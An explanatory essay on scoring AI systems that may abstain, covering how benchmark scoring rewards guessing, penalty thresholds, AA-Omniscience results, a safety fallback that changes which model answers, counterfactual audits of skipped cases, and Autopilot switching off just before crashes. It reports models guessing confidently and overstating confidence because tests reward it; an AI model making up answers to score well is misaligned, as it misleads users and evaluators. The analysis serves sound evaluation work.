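Accuracy on attempted questions is higher for the cautious model, but it can also be high for a model that answers almost nothing. The F-score penalises answering so few questions, but here it is higher for the bold model, even though 70% of the extra answers were wrong. An extra answer raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For the cautious model, that threshold is only about 27%.

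Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, a flaw the computer scientist Adam Kalai pointed out to them. Subtracting points for wrong answers avoids this problem, but someone then has to choose the size of the penalty.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary scoring encourages models to make things up. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than a blank earns. A model that admits when it is unsure will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

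Kalai and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a model that has had only its initial training on text will invent answers at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appear only once in that text. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to work them out.

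Two OpenAI models in the SimpleQA results show how little ordinary accuracy reveals about guessing:

| | o1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | 28.5% | 0.9% |
| Correct | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Incorrect | 63.4% | 90.5% |

GPT-4o-mini scored half a point higher on accuracy, which could easily be chance, but it gave 27 more wrong answers per 100 questions. A ranking by accuracy alone would still put it first. These models are now old. They also differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison illustrates the scoring problem but doesn't prove what caused the guessing.

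The argument about causes is plausible, but it relies on reasoning about incentives. A direct test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess.

Tests designed to measure hallucination already exist, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help while the best-known tests still reward guessing. They want to change how those best-known tests are scored.

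### A penalty tied to a stated threshold

Their proposed rule tells the model in advance how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect:

average score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the average score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The average score is therefore positive only when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule again, with t in place of 1 − c.

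At a threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the average is −0.2 points, so the model should decline. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

In the original SimpleQA results, none of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested got as many as half of its attempted questions right. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, they would all have scored below zero, and a model that declined every question would have come first with a score of zero.

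SimpleQA was deliberately hard, though. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A negative score on it doesn't mean the model would do more harm than good in everyday use.

### Choosing the threshold and getting models to follow it

The choice of t can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which declined 35% of them, got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.38 points, which corresponds to a threshold t of about 27%, and Claude scores higher if the penalty is larger.

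Wei and colleagues call the choice of penalty for wrong answers "somewhat arbitrary", and no single value would suit every use, because a wrong drug dose could kill someone while a wrong answer in a pub quiz does almost no harm. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and unanswered questions lets readers apply their own penalty. But this comparison is unfair to a model that answers readily and might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated the penalty, so the fairest test would run each model at several stated thresholds.

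High thresholds also magnify the effect of mistakes in the test. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are ambiguous or have a faulty reference answer. A model that answered everything correctly but was marked wrong on those questions would score 97% under ordinary scoring. With t at 0.9, it would score only 70%, because it would miss 1 point on each faulty question and lose another 9 as a penalty.

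A stated threshold also works only if models follow it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

To follow the rule, a model needs an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that the models consistently overstated it. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in answers that are right only half the time. At t = 0.75 it will give those answers and lose an average of one point on each.

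Wei and colleagues also asked models the same question 100 times and recorded how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, the strongest model in the test, that frequency roughly matched the answer's chance of being right. Repeated answers may therefore be a useful measure of a model's uncertainty even when its stated confidence is poor, although running every question 100 times takes a lot of computation.

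### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put a fixed penalty into practice. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software, which the models had to answer from memory, without searching the web. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. The score is:

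score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Unanswered questions and partly correct answers count as zero. A wrong answer loses 1 point, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. The instructions, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, don't include this threshold. A model that treats "confident" as meaning 90% sure will therefore decline many questions when answering them would have raised its score.

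They also publish a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrong (81% of the remaining 61%), not 81%. The table gives this percentage for three other models from the first round of results.

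| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, beat GPT-5 despite giving less than half as many right answers, because it declined to answer much more often. GPT-5's many wrong answers suggest that telling a model to answer only when confident has a limited effect.

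Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but say that it matters little in practice, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. Still, a score of zero could mean that a model never answers or that it is right and wrong equally often, and someone choosing a model can tell which from the share of questions it attempted.

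Scores have risen considerably since then. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings with a score of 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third with a score of 20, so it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. In the September standings, GPT-6 Astra was first with 44. MiniCPM5-1B, apparently a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate that month, 1%, probably because it declined to answer nearly every question. Like accuracy, the hallucination rate is therefore not much use on its own.

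Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out old ones that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with the old version's. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would overtake it if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it must have got fewer than half of the questions right, because it missed the top three despite making so few errors.

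Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, but scores it differently there. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the Index and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, another 5%. This changes when it pays to guess. Suppose that a model gets 1,800 of the 3,000 questions right and 360 wrong, and declines 840. It then answers 100 of the declined questions and gets 60 of them right:

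| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score on AA-Omniscience | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 62% |
| Hallucination rate | 30% | 35.1% |
| Contribution to the Index | 9.50 | 9.45 |

The extra answers raise the test score but slightly lower the Index. For this model, they would raise the Index only if about two thirds or more were right. Kalai and colleagues wanted a well-known ranking in which guessing can hurt, and the Index partly provides that. But HLE-Diamond, another set of factual and reasoning questions in the Index, still gives credit only for right answers, so a model taking that test should always guess.

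### What makes Claude Opus 5.5 fall back on another model

Artificial Analysis lists Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 with "Default Fallback", which means that a different model may answer some of the questions. Anthropic, the company that makes both, explains the arrangement for Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Automatic safety checks read every request, along with any files, search results and other material that the model reads. What happens next depends on what they flag:

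| Flagged request | Result on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Risky cybersecurity work, such as writing code to exploit a weakness | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could be put to harmful use, such as some virology | Opus 5 answers |
| Certain work on building the most advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | No model answers |

These checks assess how dangerous a request is, not whether Opus 5.5 knows the answer. According to documentation from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), only a refusal by a safety check triggers the fallback in Anthropic's similar arrangement for Claude Fable 5. If every model in the chain refuses, the user gets the last refusal.

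This is almost the reverse of a cascade, because a weaker model takes over from a stronger one, perhaps in a case that the stronger model would have got right. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice of the switch and the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so it may also answer later, harmless questions.

For developers who connect to Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's programming interface, the fallback is off until they set it up, and a flagged request produces a refusal. A developer who chooses Opus 5.5 for its published score but leaves the fallback off is therefore using a different system from the one that was tested.

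### Whose score it is

The fallback can handle a substantial part of a test. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model had fallen back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. In the September standings, Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65% with this fallback. If the 9% applies to that result, Fable 5's own right answers made up between 56% and 65% of the test, depending on how many of the fallback questions Opus 4.8 got right. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered or declined itself was therefore between 62% and 71%.

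The standings don't give the share of Opus 5.5's questions that another model answered, or define "Default Fallback". The term probably refers to Anthropic's own arrangement, in which Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions. If so, the score of 48 describes a system of up to three models. It could still be close to Opus 5.5's own score if the checks flagged few questions, but the published figures don't show whether it is.

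An evaluator doesn't have to use the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how testers of Fable 5 chose between trying to measure the model's abilities alone and measuring what a customer would get, including refusals and fallbacks. Through the programming interface, they could let Opus 4.8 retry a flagged task or count the task as a failure.

For a test like AA-Omniscience, the choice affects each measure differently. Suppose the safety checks flag 9 of 100 questions. The main model answers 62 of the other 91 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 9. The fallback model answers 4 of the flagged questions correctly and 3 incorrectly, and declines 2.

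| Treatment of the 9 flagged questions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fallback model answers | 66% | 68% | 43 |
| Count as not attempted | 62% | 53% | 42 |
| Leave out of the test | 68% | 69% | 46 |

Counting the flagged questions as not attempted gives the lowest hallucination rate by far, although the main model has no more knowledge and guesses just as often. The measure counts a safety refusal the same way as declining to answer because of uncertainty. Using the weaker fallback model adds four points to accuracy but only one to the score, because that model gives nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

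Leaving out the flagged questions gives the best score, but that score measures the main model only on subjects the checks allow. The excluded questions could be easier or harder than the rest. Models that rarely trigger such checks would also be scored on a different set of questions, unless the evaluator removed the same ones for every model.

Artificial Analysis counted Fable 5's fallbacks, so it could presumably publish right, wrong and unanswered totals for each model that contributed to a score. Readers could then see how much of Opus 5.5's result was its own, but not how it would have done on the flagged questions. To find that out, someone would have to run Opus 5.5 on them with the safety checks off, which would probably require Anthropic's cooperation.

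## Estimating accuracy on the cases a system skipped

The most direct way to estimate a system's accuracy on the cases it skipped is to make it answer them. Doing this for every case may be impractical, but a random sample is often enough.

In the first example, a system attempted 700 of 1,000 cases and got 665 right, so its overall accuracy is between 66.5% and 96.5%. Suppose its designers make it answer a random 100 of the 300 skipped cases, and it gets 60 of those right. It would probably have got about 60% of all 300 right, or 180. Adding these to the 665 gives an estimated overall accuracy of 84.5%, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 87%.

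The table shows how the range narrows with more forced answers, if 60% of them are right each time.

| Forced answers | Right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 66.5% to 96.5% |
| 30 | 18 | 79.5% to 89.5% |
| 100 | 60 | 82.1% to 86.9% |
| 200 | 120 | 83.3% to 85.7% |
| 300 | 180 | exactly 84.5% |

These figures describe only the 1,000 cases. For new cases of the same kind, the interval with 100 forced answers widens to about 81% to 88%, because the 1,000 cases are themselves a sample.

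The sample has to be random, as it does for a cascade, because the cases the system almost answered are probably easier than the rest.

A random sample can still contain too few cases from a small group. In the classifier example with a majority and a minority, the model skipped 200 majority cases and 60 minority cases. A random sample of 100 of these would include only about 23 minority cases. The designers could instead make the model answer all 60 minority cases and a random 40 of the majority cases. Each sampled majority case would then represent five skipped cases, and each minority case would represent only itself.

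On a test set, requiring the system to answer every case may be practical. *I-CALM* (2026) lets a language model answer or abstain, then requires a best guess after each abstention. The correct guesses show how many right answers the model withheld. A possible weakness is that a model may answer a question differently after declining it than if it had never had the option to abstain.

### Treating an abstention as missing data

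Outsiders often can't force a system to answer. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) describes two hypothetical image-recognition services, each with a free version that abstains on some images and a paid version that always answers. A customer who has tried only the free versions wants to know which paid version is better.

Choe and colleagues treat each abstention as a missing answer, much as a statistician treats a blank in a survey. They want to estimate:

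counterfactual score = E[S]

S is the score of the answer the system gave, or would have given if it had not skipped the case. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average of S over all cases is the system's accuracy when it has to answer everything.

The counterfactual score doesn't depend on the threshold for abstaining. With the higher threshold in the first example, the system attempts 500 cases and gets 490 right. The 500 it skips include 175 that it got right at the lower threshold and about 180 that the forced answers suggest it would get right, so the total is still 845.

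A high score on skipped cases can mean that the system abstains needlessly. Choe and colleagues contrast their measure with an earlier one by Condessa and colleagues (2017), which credits a system for answering correctly and for skipping cases it would have got wrong. In their example, two systems each face 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. Both get every easy case right and skip 40 of the hard ones. System A would get 80% of the hard cases right, and system B 60%.

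| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on attempted cases | 58 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Would be right on skipped cases | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Counterfactual score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Condessa and colleagues' score | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The earlier measure ranks B first because more of B's hidden answers are wrong. This ranking helps in judging whether a system skips the right cases, but a hospital that might later need the hidden answers should prefer A.

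### Why a fixed threshold breaks the method

The counterfactual score is possible to estimate from the visible answers if two conditions hold:

- Among cases with the same input, whether the system abstains is unrelated to whether its answer would be right.
- Every kind of case has at least some minimum chance, ε, of an attempt.

The first condition usually holds on fresh test data. A system decides whether to abstain without access to the correct answer, so the decision can't depend on anything about that answer beyond what the input reveals. The condition can fail if the test cases were also in the training data, because the system may then have learned which of them it gets wrong. A hospital can avoid this by testing with its own patients' records.

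Most of the classifiers described earlier fail the second condition. A fixed confidence threshold makes the chance of an attempt 1 for every case above it and 0 for every case below it. The system could be right or wrong on everything it skips and the visible answers would be the same, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

Extending the trend from the attempted cases can give a believable estimate for the skipped ones, but that estimate may be wrong. In the first example, accuracy is 98% on the 500 most confident answers and 87.5% on the next 200, so 60% on the rest looks believable. The trend would be a poor guide for groups like those Jones and colleagues found, on which a model was less accurate when it was more confident.

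Making the system answer a random share of the cases it would normally skip restores the second condition. If it answers one in three, ε is 1/3. Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators require something similar from companies that keep their models secret. The company would reveal the system's answers on at least an agreed share of its abstentions, without handing over the model. The regulator should probably draw the sample, because the company could pick easy cases.

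Even without forcing the system to answer, an auditor can learn something about skipped cases near the threshold. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) considers systems that defer uncertain cases to a human expert. If the owner withholds the model's predictions on those cases, the auditor can estimate the effect of deferral only near the threshold, where cases on either side are similar. The estimate doesn't cover the cases on which the model was least confident.

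### The doubly robust estimator

Choe and colleagues' method uses two statistical models, which can be quite simple. One predicts the system's score on each case from its input, having learned from the cases the system answered. The other estimates the chance that the system answers each case. The estimate is:

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ [m(xᵢ) + (aᵢ / e(xᵢ)) × (sᵢ − m(xᵢ))]

Here n is the number of cases, m(xᵢ) is the predicted score on case i, and e(xᵢ) is the estimated chance that the system answers it. aᵢ is 1 if the system answered and 0 if it didn't, and sᵢ is the actual score. The method predicts a score for every case, then corrects the predictions using the cases where the actual score is available. An answered case counts for more if it was unlikely to be answered, because it represents many similar cases that the system skipped.

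In the 1,000-case example, suppose the predicted accuracy on the skipped cases is 70%, but the actual accuracy in the audit was 60%.

| | 700 attempted | 100 forced | 200 still skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted right | 665 | 70 | 140 |
| Actually right | 665 | 60 | unknown |
| Weight of the correction | 1 | 3 | none |
| Contribution | 665 | 70 − 3 × 10 = 40 | 140 |

The contributions add up to 845, the same as before. The prediction alone would have given 875.

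If the prediction is right but the estimated chance of an answer is wrong, the result is still 845, because the prediction has no error to correct. This is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. It can fail if both are wrong. For example, with the 70% prediction and a weight of 2 instead of 3, the total is 855, which is one percentage point too high.

In general, the remaining bias is at most the typical error of one model times the typical error of the other, divided by ε. The product of the errors is therefore multiplied by 5 when ε is 0.2, and by 100 when ε is 0.01. In a planned audit, though, the designers set the chance of a forced answer, so they don't have to estimate it.

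### Tests on simulated data and photographs

Choe and colleagues first tried the method on 2,000 simulated points in a square, divided into two classes by a diagonal line, with 15% of the labels flipped. Classifier A used the correct dividing line, and classifier B used a curved one. Each abstained 80% of the time near its own line and 20% of the time elsewhere. A's overall accuracy was 86% and B's was 74%, but their selective accuracies were 86% and 81%. Selective accuracy therefore understated B's disadvantage, showing a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 12. B also attempted more cases than A (62% compared with 55%).

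They repeated the experiment 1,000 times and counted how often a 95% interval missed the true difference between A and B. A reliable method should miss about 5% of the time.

| Method of fitting the two models | Prediction only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Super learner (several methods combined) | 91% | 3% | 5% |

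The linear models failed completely because neither could represent a classifier that abstains in a band through the middle of the square. With the super learner, weighting alone was also safe, but its intervals were 12 percentage points wide, compared with 6 for the doubly robust intervals.

The minimum chance of an attempt was 20% in this test. When Choe and colleagues lowered it, the intervals began to miss the true value too often. That limit is specific to this simulation, and a lower minimum might work for a simpler or larger problem. A system with a 1% chance of forcing an answer on each skipped case would get only about three answers from 300 skipped cases, but about 10,000 from a million.

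The second set of tests used 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-100. Choe and colleagues could see the hidden answers, so they knew the true differences. They scored the classifiers' probabilities on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Comparison | True difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers, fixed thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same answers, two random abstention rules | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
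| Different answers, same random abstention rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals contain the true difference, though the third only just does. Choe and colleagues explain that the first result was partly luck, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that the method works with a fixed threshold. The two classifiers skipped similar photographs and had similar average scores on the ones they skipped (0.604 and 0.576), so the errors in the two estimates largely cancelled out. The errors might not cancel for two systems that fail on different kinds of case.

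### Auditing models that the system switched off

The same approach works for component models. Choe and colleagues point out that a two-stage cascade is a pair of abstaining classifiers, in which the large model answers exactly when the small one doesn't. We can estimate how well either model would do alone only if it has some chance of answering every kind of case.

Suppose that an ensemble has switched off one of its models. Its designers pick 500 recent cases at random, shadow-run the model on them and compare its answers with the system's:

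| | Switched-off model right | Switched-off model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 380 | 70 |
| System wrong | 30 | 20 |

The model was right and the system was wrong on 30 cases, or 6% (95% interval about 4% to 8%). The papers on language-model teams don't report this figure. On its own, it makes deactivation look worse than it is, because switching the model back on might not correct those 30 answers and could introduce errors in some of the 70 that the system got right without it.

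So the designers should also work out what the system would have answered with every model on. If the full vote corrects 12 of the 30 and spoils 7 of the 70, it gets a net five more cases right, a gain of one percentage point. With only 19 changed answers, the confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 2.7 points, so the gain could be due to chance. At the same rates, the designers would need about 1,500 shadow runs for the interval to exclude zero.

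When several models are off, the designers need to run all of them on the sampled cases. The share of cases on which at least one was right will then include more lucky guesses, so the comparison with the full system matters more.

A router's records are a poor substitute for a random sample because, as *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes, they don't include results from the models it didn't choose. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) combines such records with data from randomised choices of model. This suggests that a company could keep its ordinary router for most questions and pick a model at random for a few.

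Recomputing a vote is easy because the other models' answers stay the same. In a language-model team, a returning agent's message could change what the others write, so the designers would have to rerun the whole discussion. *The Replay Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents that switch models partway through a task. A different model may take a different action, such as opening another file, and every later step then starts from a situation the original run never reached. Statistical corrections don't easily solve this because the second condition doesn't hold. A model can write practically anything, so the original model had almost no chance of producing most of the actions the other model might take.

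### The cost of an audit

Shadow runs use computing time, but limiting them to a small sample can keep the increase small. For MetaSE on a Raspberry Pi, running all ten models in a random 5% of windows would add about 2 milliseconds, or 8%, to the average time per window.

Obtaining the correct answers often costs more than the computing. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reduces this cost by having a cheap automatic judge score every case and collecting true labels for only some of them. The judge's scores play a similar role to the predictions in the doubly robust estimator, and comparing them with the true labels shows how far to correct them. Fewer labels are needed when the judge is good. The comparison should also expose a bad judge, provided that the labeled cases include the kinds on which it fails.

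Designers comparing two systems' accuracy on all cases need labels only where the systems disagree, but when the systems can abstain, designers may also need labels where they agree. Suppose two classifiers make the same predictions on two cases, one of which is wrong, and each answers only the case it is more confident about. If they choose different cases, one classifier has a selective accuracy of 100% and the other 0%, and designers need the labels to tell which is which. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) provides a test for whether the labels collected so far settle such a comparison, whatever the remaining ones turn out to be. It also gives a minimum number of labels in advance, so a team can see whether its budget is clearly too small.

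Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare, severe mistakes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates bounds on the average loss in the worst cases, much like the range of 66.5% to 96.5% for accuracy. It then ranks the cases with missing outcomes by how much revealing each outcome would narrow those bounds per dollar. An audit could use this ranking to choose some cases and draw others at random to estimate average accuracy.

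An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one planned check, so designers who check the results every week are more likely to see a false alarm. Choe and colleagues also give a somewhat wider interval that, for large samples, remains valid however often designers check.

### Forced answers that could do harm

Showing a user a wrong forced answer does little damage in an audit of school mathematics questions, but in medicine it could lead to the wrong treatment. If IDx-DR had to give a result for a blurred photograph, the clinic should record the result for the audit without acting on it, as in COMPOSER's silent trial, and still refer the patient.

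Hiding the forced answers is risky because one may be right about a serious illness. Before the audit, a hospital should decide who will review these answers and how quickly. It also shouldn't let these answers influence the expert who supplies the correct diagnosis, since that would make the system look more accurate than it is.

Some systems act rather than just give answers. Choe and colleagues mention a partly automated car that alerts the driver when it is unsure. If the driver isn't paying attention, the car may have to rely on its own judgement, so its hidden decisions matter a great deal. But forcing it to keep control on a public road for an audit would be reckless. It would be safer to record what the car would have done, or to put it in the same situation on a closed track or in a simulator. Auditors can compare the recording with the correct reading of the scene, but it can't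 fully show what would have happened next.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A forced answer is useful only if someone can check it against the correct answer. Sometimes the correct answer is missing too, because the system skipped the case. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017).

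Bail decisions are the usual example. A court can find out whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases that person. Making a prediction system give answers for detained defendants therefore doesn't reveal whether those answers are right.

Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which researchers have studied for decades. Doctors usually give the definitive test to patients who already seem ill, so a system's accuracy is measured on an unrepresentative group. The IDx-DR trial largely avoided this because experts also graded the patients the system skipped.

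The doubly robust method can help here too if the records contain everything that influenced the decision. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses such a method to estimate how well a model will work in a new population with no recorded outcomes, correcting for both the missing labels and the differences between the populations. But a judge may notice something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then support only a range of possible results. A single figure requires two assumptions similar to those of Choe and colleagues: that the recorded information explains which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome.

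Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around this by using differences between judges. Suppose two judges receive similar cases, and one releases 90 of 100 defendants while the other releases 80. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, remove the ten that the system rates as riskiest, and compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court with how many of the stricter judge's 80 did. Everyone in the comparison was released, so researchers have their outcomes. The method still provides no evidence about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

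When no such comparison is possible, experts can guess what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can hide whether a patient would have recovered. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and experts' opinions for the rest. It makes sense to keep the two sets of results separate, because a system that agrees with the experts may be making the same mistakes.

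### Crashes shortly after driver assistance switches off

A counting rule can also make abstentions visible. Driver-assistance systems sometimes switch off just before a crash, and statistics that cover only systems that were on at impact omit those crashes.

NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Choe and colleagues cite this investigation as an example of abstentions that artificially improve a system's safety figures.

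The timing doesn't prove that Tesla intended this. Streetsblog USA's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022) cites Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who says engineers normally override some functions just before a collision. For example, a car should stop trying to hold its speed while automatic emergency braking continues. Emergency braking intervened in about half of the sixteen crashes. But a crash that began under Autopilot should count as an Autopilot crash, whatever the reason for the switch-off.

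Since 2021, NHTSA's reporting order has required companies to report certain serious crashes if a driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, even if the system had switched off before impact. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers the period from 30 seconds before the crash begins until the crash ends. It applies to fully automated systems and to those that control both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. An attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts, even if the system rejects it.

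In May 2026 NHTSA confirmed that it was keeping the 30-second window. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives two safety reasons: handing control between the car and the driver takes time, and the driver may not realise which of them is in control ("mode confusion"). Changing the window would also make new reports harder to compare with old ones. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation and has asked for more data on how long the window should be.

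Any window will include some crashes that had nothing to do with the system. A driver who takes over 25 seconds before a crash may have had plenty of time to avoid it. The rule therefore works best for finding crashes worth investigating, which is how NHTSA uses it. The reports can't show which company's system is safest, because the order doesn't collect each system's mileage.
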